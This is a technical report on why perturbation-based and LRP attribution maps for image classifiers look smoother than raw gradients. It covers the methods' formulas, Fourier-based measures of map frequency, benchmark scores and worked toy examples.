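# Why perturbation and LRP attribution maps look cleaner than raw gradients

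## Attribution maps and the methods being compared

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "lighthouse". An attribution map is an array with the same shape as the image that gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition and describes the usual display, a heatmap with red where a pixel raised the score and blue where it lowered it. People who build or audit classifiers use the maps to check what a decision is based on, for example whether a network that labels a photograph "car" is relying on the road.

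Different methods produce visibly different maps for the same image and network. The oldest method, which also needs the least computation, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Its maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the image and matching the object only roughly. Methods that cover parts of the image and record how the score changes produce smooth blobs, usually over the object. Many maps from a third approach, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also look clean. The smoother maps often score better on benchmarks too, but they are not necessarily more accurate, because a grainy map could correctly show a decision that depends on scattered pixels.

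### The methods

In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $f(x)$ is the score of the class in question. The notation mostly follows *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods in a common mathematical language.

The raw gradient is the derivative itself:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The raw gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes by a tiny amount and all other pixels stay fixed. It is also called a saliency map or VanillaGrad, and some versions take the absolute value. One backward pass through the network computes the derivative for every pixel.

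Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its raw gradient, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ for pixel $i$. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, this product is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the sum. In a deep network, it only approximates the pixel's contribution locally.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image:

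$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The averaging corrects for saturation. A very important feature may have a gradient close to zero at the real image because it has already raised the score as far as it can. The scores in an Integrated Gradients map add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the resulting gradients:

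$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017). Their maps looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey point out that, with enough samples, the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the classifier's score averaged over noisy copies of each input. This is not true of the version that takes absolute values before averaging.

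Grad-CAM runs the backward pass only as far as the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. It weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, $\alpha_k$, adds them up and sets negative values to zero:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result must then be enlarged to the size of the image. The grids are often only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, so a Grad-CAM map cannot contain fine detail.

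Occlusion and RISE are perturbation methods, which change parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch of some neutral value, usually grey, across the image and gives the pixels under the patch the resulting drop in score:

$$f(x)-f(x \text{ with the patch covered})$$

The patch is usually much larger than a pixel. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) used patches of 32 by 32 pixels and moved them 16 pixels at a time.

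RISE covers many places at once and at random. It multiplies the image by $N$ random masks $m^{(1)},\dots,m^{(N)}$, with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and gives a pixel a high score if the class probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible:

$$\frac{1}{N\,p}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(x\odot m^{(n)}\big)\, m^{(n)}_i$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $p$ is the average visibility of a pixel. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw each mask as a small grid of zeros and ones and enlarge it by interpolation. They do this because masking pixels one by one can change the score erratically and would require far more masks for a good estimate. They also note that the enlarged masks make the final map smooth.

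LRP works on the inside of the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it as a way to decompose a decision into contributions from single pixels. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. The basic rule divides in proportion to what each input contributed:

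$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ the share that $k$ has already received. Leaving aside the constant bias terms in each layer, the shares add up to the same total all the way down. Other rules favour positive contributions, and the choice of rule has a large effect on how the map looks.

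How the map looks also depends on the colour scale. A raw gradient typically has a few pixels with values far larger than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a map may look almost entirely black unless the scale is capped at about the 99th percentile. On photographs, they also got clearer pictures from absolute values than from signed ones. Visual comparisons between published maps are therefore weak evidence unless the display settings match.

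### What "prediction-based" covers

Much of the current debate goes back to *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024), which compares methods that use the gradient with methods that only query the model's outputs. A 2023 version called the output-only methods "prediction-based", but the 2024 version calls them "black-box" and the gradient methods "white-box". It labels Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from the last layers only, "gray-box".

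Occlusion and RISE are prediction-based in this strict sense, so they would work on a model behind an online service that returns only scores. LRP would not, because it runs backwards through every layer and needs each layer's weights and activations. It is prediction-based only in the wider sense that it divides up the prediction score. The comparison by Muzellec and colleagues on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, includes no form of LRP, so their findings about black-box methods do not carry over to LRP. In some respects LRP is closer to the gradient methods, and under one common rule and network type it gives the same map as gradient × input.

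On the same graphics card, Muzellec and colleagues needed 0.78 seconds to compute raw gradients for 100 images and 626 seconds to compute RISE maps for them. If the grain in a gradient is disposable, filtering it out can save hundreds of seconds of perturbation, but otherwise the filter discards useful information.

### Three things called frequency

The literature describes grain in terms of frequency, and it uses that word for three different quantities.

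Map frequency is how quickly the scores in an attribution map change from pixel to pixel. A row of scores that runs 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 has low map frequency, while one that runs 0.9, −0.7, 0.8, −0.9 has high map frequency, or grain.

Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes across the image. An image of one constant shade has only the lowest frequency, while a sharp edge adds high ones (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Frequency Principle*). Texture also adds high frequencies, so a close-up of fur has much more high-frequency content than a clear sky.

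Function frequency, which Xu and colleagues call response frequency, is how quickly the classifier's output changes as pixel values change. Take a toy classifier with a single pixel whose value runs from 0 to 1:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The sine term has a very high function frequency. It changes the score by at most 0.01, but it makes the derivative, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, swing between −9 and 11.

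A result about one of these quantities may not hold for another. For example, networks tend to learn low function frequencies before high ones, but *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that this does not automatically imply the same for image frequencies.

This confusion is easy to make with attribution maps. If a classifier recognises a fox by the fine texture of its fur, covering the fur with an occluding patch lowers the score, and the Occlusion map shows a broad, smooth bump over the animal. The map frequency is low, yet the decision depends on high image frequencies. The map correctly shows where the evidence is, but not what kind of evidence it is. A linear classifier whose weights alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard has the lowest possible function frequency, because its score changes at a constant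 rate along any direction. Yet its raw gradient is a chessboard for every image.

For the raw gradient there is one firm link between map frequency and image frequency. If $\delta$ is a faint pattern added to the image, the score changes by approximately

$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

When $\delta$ is a fine chessboard, this sum is large only if the gradient contains a chessboard component. Fine grain in a raw gradient therefore means that adding some faint, fine patterns to this image changes the score. It doesn't show how much the fine patterns already in the image, at their actual strength, contribute to the score.

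### Artefacts and exact derivatives

Researchers who distrust grainy maps often call the grain an artefact, meaning structure in the map that does not reflect what the decision depends on. Artefacts can come from the attribution method or from the network's architecture.

Gradient × input clearly produces artefacts of its own. Smilkov and colleagues observe that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can leave an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. They add that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relied on it. The smoothness that enlarged masks give RISE maps also comes from the method.

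Many network architectures contain max-pooling layers, which shrink an internal grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, these layers pass the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value and zero to the others in the block. Muzellec and colleagues trace chessboard-like patterns in gradients, which they call artefacts, largely to these layers.

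Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, is exact apart from rounding error, so grain in a raw gradient is a property of the function the network computes. Ancona and colleagues write the derivative as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. Their formula covers pooling layers too. The derivative does not exist at isolated points where the function has a kink, but an image almost never lands on one. If a pooling layer leaves a chessboard pattern in the gradient, the network really is more sensitive at some pixels than at their neighbours, and a small enough change to one of those pixels moves the score at the rate shown on the map.

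People dispute whether this fact matters to the decision. In the toy classifier above, the derivative at some pixel values is −9, which suggests that the pixel counts heavily against the class, but raising the same pixel from 0 to 1 increases the score by about 1. The derivative is correct, but it is a poor guide to the pixel's effect over its full range. Calling architectural grain an artefact amounts to claiming that trained networks behave like this toy on real photographs, which needs evidence beyond the appearance of the map.

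### Two benchmark scores

Since nobody has a correct map to compare against, benchmarks test attribution maps by altering the image. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the most common pair of tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from highest score to lowest and tracks the class probability. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value, but they insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image because a sharp-edged patch on a plain canvas can itself look like an object, such as a balloon.

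The insertion-minus-deletion score is the difference between the two areas, and higher is better. In one control experiment with raw gradients, Muzellec and colleagues measured an insertion area of 0.316 and a deletion area of 0.127, which gives a score of 0.189. The measure is still in use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports it for vision transformers, a newer type of classifier.

The other score is μFidelity, from a definition by Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It takes many random sets $S$ of pixels, all of the same size, and sets the pixels in each one to a baseline value. Then it computes the correlation between the sum of the map's scores $\phi_i$ in the set and the drop in the output:

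$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ \ f(x)-f(x\text{ with } S \text{ at baseline})\Big)$$

The names are a trap. Bhatt and colleagues call this correlation "faithfulness", while Muzellec and colleagues use that word for insertion minus deletion.

The insertion-minus-deletion score depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, whereas μFidelity also depends on the sizes of the map's values. Squaring every value in a map of positive values leaves the insertion-minus-deletion score unchanged but will usually change μFidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that such criteria also differ in what they report, with most giving an average over their comparisons and others a correlation. A method can therefore do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other without any error in either.

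### The rival explanations

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues considered whether the grainy maps describe the network faithfully or whether the derivative fluctuates at small scales in ways that mean little. Later work has looked for causes in the network's layers, the smoother methods and the benchmarks. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

- The network really does rely on fine detail in the image, and the raw gradient shows this while smoother maps hide it.
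- Taking a derivative exaggerates small, fast wiggles in the classifier's output, an effect that *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes by calling the gradient a high-pass filter.
- Downsampling layers, which include max-pooling and convolutions that skip positions, put the grain into the gradient, as Muzellec and colleagues argue.
- Perturbation methods and some LRP rules have smoothing built into them, so their maps would look clean even if the decision depended on scattered pixels.
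- The benchmarks reward smooth maps, or reward methods that alter the image in much the same way as the benchmark does, so a higher score need not mean a more accurate map.

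## Measurements of how much fine detail the maps contain

The colour scale changes how grainy a map looks, so two research groups have measured map frequency directly. Both use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an attribution map as a sum of waves. Each wave has a direction and a frequency, counted in cycles across the image. In a map 224 pixels wide, the slowest wave rises and falls once over the full width, and the fastest alternates from one pixel to the next, which makes 112 cycles. For a map $\phi$ of $W$ by $H$ pixels, the wave with $u$ horizontal and $v$ vertical cycles has the coefficient

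$$F(u,v)=\sum_{a,b}\phi(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ua}{W}+\frac{vb}{H}\right)}$$

The squared size of the coefficient, $|F(u,v)|^2$, is the wave's power. A smooth blob has nearly all its power at low frequencies, while a grainy map also has a lot at high frequencies.

### Spectra by method family

Muzellec and colleagues averaged the spectra of attribution maps for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They did this for three classifiers: ResNet50V2 (a revision of ResNet50), ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches before processing it. A wave's direction doesn't affect how fine the detail is, so they averaged the power of all waves of the same frequency. This gave one curve of power against frequency for each attribution method, which they call the method's Fourier signature.

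They then reduce each curve to its slope. Power normally falls as frequency rises, so the slope is negative. A steep negative slope means the map contains little fine detail, while a slope near zero means high frequencies have almost as much power as low ones.

The method families differ clearly on this measure, with gradient methods having the most high-frequency power and perturbation methods the least. Grad-CAM, which was run only on the two convolutional networks, lies between them. The slopes are plotted without printed values, so the comparison ranks the families but does not show how much rougher one method's maps are than another's.

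Two slips in the paper could mislead a reader who looks up these results. In one sentence, the direction of the slopes is interpreted opposite to the paper's own definition, which is the version that fits the spectra. An appendix figure's caption also mistakenly assigns the smooth spectra to the gradient methods. The 2023 version, *Gradient strikes back*, had a nearly identical caption under a figure with the two rows in the other order, so the authors probably swapped the rows and kept the old wording.

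The 2023 version also measured grain in two other ways. One was a Laplacian, which approximates the second derivative and responds when a pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. Along a single row of pixels it amounts to

$$\phi(a-1)-2\phi(a)+\phi(a+1)$$

The second difference at a point in a row is the sum of its two neighbors minus twice its own value. At the two middle points, it is 0.1 and −0.1 for the smooth row 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, and 3.1 and −3.2 for the grainy row 0.9, −0.7, 0.8, −0.9.

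The other measure was the size of the map's file after lossless compression. A smooth map compresses well because it is predictable, while random grain hardly compresses at all. File size is a less direct measure of frequency. A perfect chessboard has the highest possible map frequency but compresses to a very small file, because a short instruction can reproduce it. This limitation matters here because Muzellec and colleagues find chessboard patterns in gradients. Both measures still gave the same ordering as the spectra, with more fine detail in gradient maps than in maps from perturbation methods.

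### Expected Frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, give values for individual methods. Their measure, Expected Frequency, is the average frequency in the map, with each frequency weighted by its power:

$$\mathrm{EF}(\phi)=\int \omega\, S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is frequency and $S(\omega)$ is the power at that frequency, averaged over directions and scaled so that the total is 1. A map with half its power at 2 cycles and half at 10 has the same Expected Frequency, 6, as a map with all its power at 6 cycles, although the two would look quite different.

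Before taking the transform, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace each pixel's score with its rank within the map. This stops the few extreme pixels in a raw gradient from dominating the spectrum, but the measure then no longer matches what a viewer sees. If most of a map is close to zero, two background pixels with scores of 0.0001 and 0.0002 can end up far apart in rank, so invisible noise counts as heavily as visible grain. They acknowledge that the ranking is very sensitive to small variations in the gradient, and they average over 1,000 images to compensate. Averaging reduces random variation, but ranking still raises the Expected Frequency of every map with a faint, noisy background, even if the map looks clean.

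They tested seven methods, including two not yet described in this report. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network. The first column of the table is for a plain convolutional network that they trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. This network uses ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The other two columns are for networks already trained on ImageNet. Lower values mean smoother maps, and only comparisons within a column are reliable.

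| Method | Plain ReLU network | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .390 | .263 | .222 |
| Integrated Gradients | .396 | .253 | .221 |
| LRP | .394 | .282 | undefined |
| DeepLIFT | .394 | .254 | .224 |
| Guided backpropagation | .300 | .294 | .222 |
| SmoothGrad | .286 | .247 | .221 |
| Grad-CAM | .293 | .133 | .181 |

The Grad-CAM value for ResNet50 is .133, as in the published conference paper. Text copies of the preprint have 1.133, which must be an error because the paper lists the difference from the raw gradient as .130.

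The family averages hide differences between methods. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both average many gradients, and Muzellec and colleagues put both in the gradient family. On the plain network, SmoothGrad lowers Expected Frequency by 27%, while Integrated Gradients barely changes it. Averaging gradients therefore does not by itself remove grain. It seems to matter which images the gradients come from, and the final multiplication in Integrated Gradients can put the photograph's edges back into the map.

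The ranking of methods by smoothness on one network is also a poor guide to their ranking on another. SmoothGrad's reduction is 27% on the plain network, 6% on ResNet50 and almost zero on the vision transformer. Guided backpropagation is 23% smoother than the raw gradient on the plain network but 12% rougher on ResNet50. Only Grad-CAM is clearly smoother than the raw gradient on all three networks.

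Differences of about 1%, such as .394 against .390, deserve little weight. Mehrpanah and colleagues left out the standard deviations across images because they were so small, but those measure only variation between photographs. Expected Frequency also varied visibly between small networks that they retrained from different random starting weights.

The table does not include Occlusion or RISE. The direct evidence that perturbation maps have low map frequency comes from Muzellec and colleagues, who did not test LRP. No measurement in either paper covers the raw gradient, perturbation methods and LRP together.

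### Which LRP the table describes

LRP maps were no smoother than raw gradients here, despite LRP's reputation for clean maps. The two were nearly equally rough on the plain network, and LRP was 7% rougher on ResNet50. The propagation rule is probably why LRP was not smoother.

Mehrpanah and colleagues do not say which LRP rule they used, but they computed the ImageNet values with Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. Captum's source code applies the ε-rule to every layer by default. This is the basic LRP rule with a small constant, ε, added to keep the denominator away from zero.

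The missing LRP values also suggest that the LRP maps were made with Captum's defaults. Captum's LRP code accepts ReLU and tanh as activation functions and stops with an error on unsupported ones. LRP is listed as "undefined" for the vision transformer, which uses the GELU activation function, and for a variant of the plain network with a smoothed ReLU. Only the two networks with ordinary ReLU have LRP values.

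If the rule was the ε-rule, the result is unsurprising, because on a ReLU network this rule gives nearly the same map as gradient × input and so should keep most of the gradient's fine detail. In that case, the values .394 and .282 apply to one version of LRP and don't measure how smooth the maps are under rules that favour positive contributions.

The ResNet50 value needs some extra caution. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including a ResNet50. They could not run Captum's LRP on any of the networks because each contained a layer type that the code rejects. Getting a value for ResNet50 probably took a compatible copy or some adaptation, and that choice may have affected the result.

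### The grid behind Grad-CAM maps

Grad-CAM maps are smooth because the method computes its scores on a small grid. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, this grid is 7 by 7 for most of the networks. Enlarging it to the image's 224 by 224 pixels stretches each cell by a factor of 32 in both directions, so the finished map has only 49 independent values across its 50,176 pixels.

A Grad-CAM map with seven cells in a row can represent at most 3.5 cycles across the image, compared with 112 for a map computed pixel by pixel. The grid size sets this limit regardless of what the classifier has learned, so the low map frequency does not show whether the network uses fine detail.

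The enlargement can also make the 7 by 7 grid visible as blocks in the maps, as Nishankar and colleagues found on Swin-B and PVT-v2, two vision transformers that shrink their internal grids in stages. The blocks are an artefact of the method, but the network's architecture determines their size. Their sharp borders contain high frequencies. This may be why Grad-CAM's Expected Frequency on ResNet50 is still half that of the raw gradient, when a ceiling of 3.5 cycles would suggest a much larger drop.

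The grid also distorts sparseness, another common description of attribution maps. Nishankar and colleagues measure sparseness with a coefficient that is near 0 when all pixels have similar scores and near 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the attribution. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.034, the raw gradient 0.461 and Grad-CAM 0.597. They warn that methods working on coarse regions can score as sparser for that reason alone, and they advise against using the measure to rank methods by quality.

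Sparseness cannot substitute for map frequency, because the sparseness coefficient does not depend on where the scores are. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a smooth map makes it grainy but leaves its sparseness unchanged. "Sparse" and "grainy" are easy to confuse in descriptions of raw gradients, but a map can be either one without the other.

### One observation, two readings

Muzellec and colleagues and Mehrpanah and colleagues agree that raw gradients contain a lot of fine detail, and they draw nearly opposite conclusions from it. The first group considers most of that detail noise and recommends filtering it out. The second treats it as a sign that the network relies on high-frequency information, for theoretical reasons that a later section examines, and regards smoothing as a possible loss of faithfulness. They estimate that loss by how far a method's Expected Frequency departs from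 the raw gradient's:

$$\Delta\mathrm{EF}(\phi)=\big|\mathrm{EF}(\text{raw gradient})-\mathrm{EF}(\phi)\big|$$

The raw gradient gets a perfect zero by definition, so this number cannot test whether the raw gradient is the right map. A small difference doesn't show that two maps agree either. Shifting a map 50 pixels to the left and wrapping the cut-off part around to the other side leaves the power of every wave unchanged. The shifted map may highlight the sky instead of the bird, but its Expected Frequency is identical. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance to shifts as an advantage, and it is one for measuring grain, but it also means that the measure cannot show whether the highlighted pixels are the ones that mattered.

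The two toy classifiers from the previous section show why no measurement of map frequency can settle the dispute. For the linear classifier with alternating weights, the chessboard in the raw gradient is correct at every pixel. The classifier with the sine term can be extended to a whole photograph by adding up the same function over all pixels. Its raw gradient is also grainy, but every pixel has about the same effect over its full range, so the accurate map for changes of that size is flat. Both gradients have high map frequency, but smoothing would remove correct detail from the first map and make the second more accurate.

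## Analysis: why perturbation maps come out smooth

Unlike the raw gradient, occlusion and RISE change many pixels together and by a large amount. Changing pixels in groups smooths the map for any classifier, including one that relies on pixel-fine detail. Changing them by a large amount is a real advantage, because the derivative can be close to zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. In a linear model, the score changes at a constant rate, so the size of the pixel change makes no difference and any smoothing must come from the grouping.

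### Occlusion as a moving sum

Take a linear classifier with score

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

and write $c_i=w_i x_i$ for the contribution of pixel $i$, which is its gradient × input. Setting all pixels in a patch $P$ to zero removes their terms from the sum, so the Occlusion score of the patch is

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }P\text{ at zero})=\sum_{i\in P}c_i$$

Sliding the patch across the image therefore computes a moving sum of the gradient × input map. A fill value of zero is not necessarily black, because preprocessing usually subtracts an average colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking an image after preprocessing fills the masked area with whatever colour has become zero. For any other fill value $g$, each pixel contributes $w_i(x_i-g)$, and the result is still a moving sum.

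Summing contributions over a patch can hide large differences between pixels. Suppose four pixels in a row contribute 4, −3, 4 and −3 to the classifier's score. A patch two pixels wide has three positions, and the contributions inside it sum to 1 at each. The Occlusion map is therefore flat, although deleting a single pixel would change the classifier's score by 3 or 4 points. A different classifier in which every pixel contributes 0.5 would produce the same map.

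The loss is just as easy to state in terms of map frequency. Averaging over $L$ neighbouring pixels multiplies the height of a wave with $k$ cycles across $W$ pixels by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi kL/W)}{L\,\sin(\pi k/W)}\right|$$

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, this factor is zero at 7 cycles and every higher multiple of 7, including the pixel-by-pixel alternation at 112. Waves faster than 7 cycles keep at most about 22% of their amplitude, and the finest at most about 3%. Petsiuk and colleagues compared Occlusion with RISE using a 64-pixel window, which has its first zero at 3.5 cycles.

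Overlapping patches add more smoothing, because each pixel usually receives the average score of all the patches that covered it. With the settings Samek and colleagues used, a 32-pixel patch moved 16 pixels at a time, the patch has 13 positions in each direction on a 224×224 image, so all 50,176 scores in the map come from 169 measurements.

A deep network isn't linear, but a similar formula holds. Ancona and colleagues show that deleting one pixel gives its value times the average derivative on the way down to zero. The same calculus applied to a patch gives

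$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }P\text{ at zero})=\sum_{i\in P}x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x\text{ with }P\text{ dimmed to }\alpha\big)\,d\alpha$$

The patch score is still a sum over the patch, but the terms now depend on where the patch lies, so neighbouring patches can differ more than they would in a linear model. Averaging over overlapping patches smooths those differences too, whatever the network computes.

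### RISE as a blur

With the settings of Petsiuk and colleagues, RISE makes a map as follows.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each visible with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which turns the borders between cells into gradual ramps.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset, so that the cells do not always fall in the same places.
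4. Multiply the photograph by this mask and record the class probability.
5. Repeat with 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, or 8,000 for ResNet50. Average the masks, weighting each by its probability, and divide by the average visibility.

Coarse grids remain normal practice. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 8 by 8 cells and 4,000 masks.

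With unlimited masks, the score of pixel $i$ approaches the expression that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives for RISE, here with $M$ for the random mask and $p$ for the average visibility:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,M_i\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\big]+\frac{1}{p}\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(x\odot M),M_i\big)$$

The second form follows from the definition of covariance. Its first term is the same for every pixel, so all the structure in the map comes from the covariance between the output and the pixel's visibility. For the linear classifier, $f(x\odot M)=b+\sum_j c_jM_j$, and the formula becomes

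$$S_i=\underbrace{b+p\sum_j c_j}_{\text{same for every pixel}}+\frac{1}{p}\sum_j\operatorname{Cov}(M_i,M_j)\,c_j$$

RISE therefore returns, up to a constant, gradient × input blurred by the covariance of the masks, so pixels that tend to be visible together share their contributions. In the 7 by 7 setting, a cell spans about 37 pixels after enlargement. Interpolation links each pixel to the nearest cells on either side, so the blur reaches about 73 pixels in each direction.

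The table applies the methods to the row with contributions 4, −3, 4, −3, using $b=0$, a zero baseline and half the pixels visible. It leaves out RISE's interpolation and shifting.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 4 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Occlusion, two-pixel patches, averaged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
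| RISE, every pixel masked separately | 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| RISE, cells two pixels wide | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RISE with separate pixels keeps the alternation, while RISE with wider cells loses it. Random masking as such does not smooth the map.

*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) bases its interpolated masks on the intuition that a pixel close to an important one is often important too. This is a reasonable assumption for locating an object, but it presupposes much of the answer when used to argue about whether networks use fine detail.

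RISE maps also contain random error because they are computed from a finite number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues show failures in which background noise remains. Because every mask is smooth, this noise appears as soft blotches instead of grain, so a smooth map is not necessarily less noisy, and a viewer can easily mistake a blotch for evidence.

### A penalty on sharp masks

Some perturbation methods search for one good mask instead of averaging many random ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability collapse. A mask value $m(u)$ of 1 leaves pixel $u$ alone and a value of 0 blurs it heavily. They minimise

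$$\lambda_1\sum_u\big(1-m(u)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_u|\nabla m(u)|^{\beta}+f(x\text{ edited by }m)$$

The first term penalizes every pixel removed, and the last is the class probability that remains. The middle term penalizes abrupt changes in the mask. They set $\beta=3$, which penalizes sharp edges heavily. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise spread evenly over ten steps adds 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01. They also learn the mask on a 28 by 28 grid, enlarge it eightfold, blur it, and shift it by a few random pixels during the search.

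The smoothing was justified because, without it, the search found masks that fooled GoogLeNet instead of removing the object. One mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. These failures are evidence that GoogLeNet responds to some fine patterns, but the masks introduced those patterns, so they reveal little about the fine detail already in the photograph.

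To check the smooth masks, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, converted them to binary shapes and used them to edit 5,000 ImageNet images. The class probability fell quickly whether they filled the region with a constant colour, noise or blur, so the masks had evidently found regions that matter. The method cannot show whether a finer set of pixels inside each region would have been enough, because the penalty rules out such masks. It also failed to produce clear maps for very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the penalties.

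### What large changes reveal

The case for perturbation methods is much stronger when the classifier is not linear. Consider a score that rises with a pixel's value and then levels off:

$$f(x)=\min(x,1),\qquad x=2$$

At $x=2$ the function is flat, so the raw gradient and gradient × input are both 0 and mark the pixel as irrelevant. Setting the pixel to zero lowers the function's output from 1 to 0, so Occlusion gives the pixel an attribution of 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function to show that the gradient can assign zero attribution to the only input that changed the output.

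Both answers are arithmetically correct. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and Occlusion describes the effect of a complete removal. Ancona and colleagues argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know about the removal. They compare two investments that return 1.05 and 10 dollars per dollar. The second has the larger derivative, so it is the better place for the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000.

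Measuring the effect of a perturbation can also show that a map is misleading. In a photograph of a truck, a method that passes a signal backwards through the network highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the truck probability rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

But removing one pixel at a time can also miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs whose output is $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$. When both inputs are 1, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so one-pixel Occlusion gives both a score of zero. The gradient is also zero for both. Covering the two with a single patch lowers the output by 1. RISE also picks them out, because with half the pixels visible, each of the two scores 1, while an irrelevant third pixel scores 0.75.

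Photographs are full of this kind of redundancy, since one pixel of fur carries much the same evidence as the next. Wide patches are therefore useful for revealing evidence that neighbouring pixels share, but they also blur the map, which makes it look cleaner. An Occlusion map made with a single patch size cannot separate these two effects.

### Why Integrated Gradients can stay grainy

Integrated Gradients corrects for saturation without covering any patches. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ with a baseline of 0, the path runs through values $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second:

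$$2\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2\cdot\tfrac12=1$$

That matches the effect of removing the pixel. In the two-input example, it gives each input 0.5.

However, every image on the path is a faded copy of the same photograph, so the method averages over brightness, not position, and does not mix neighbouring pixels. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same all along the path, so the alternating contributions are unchanged, as in the table.

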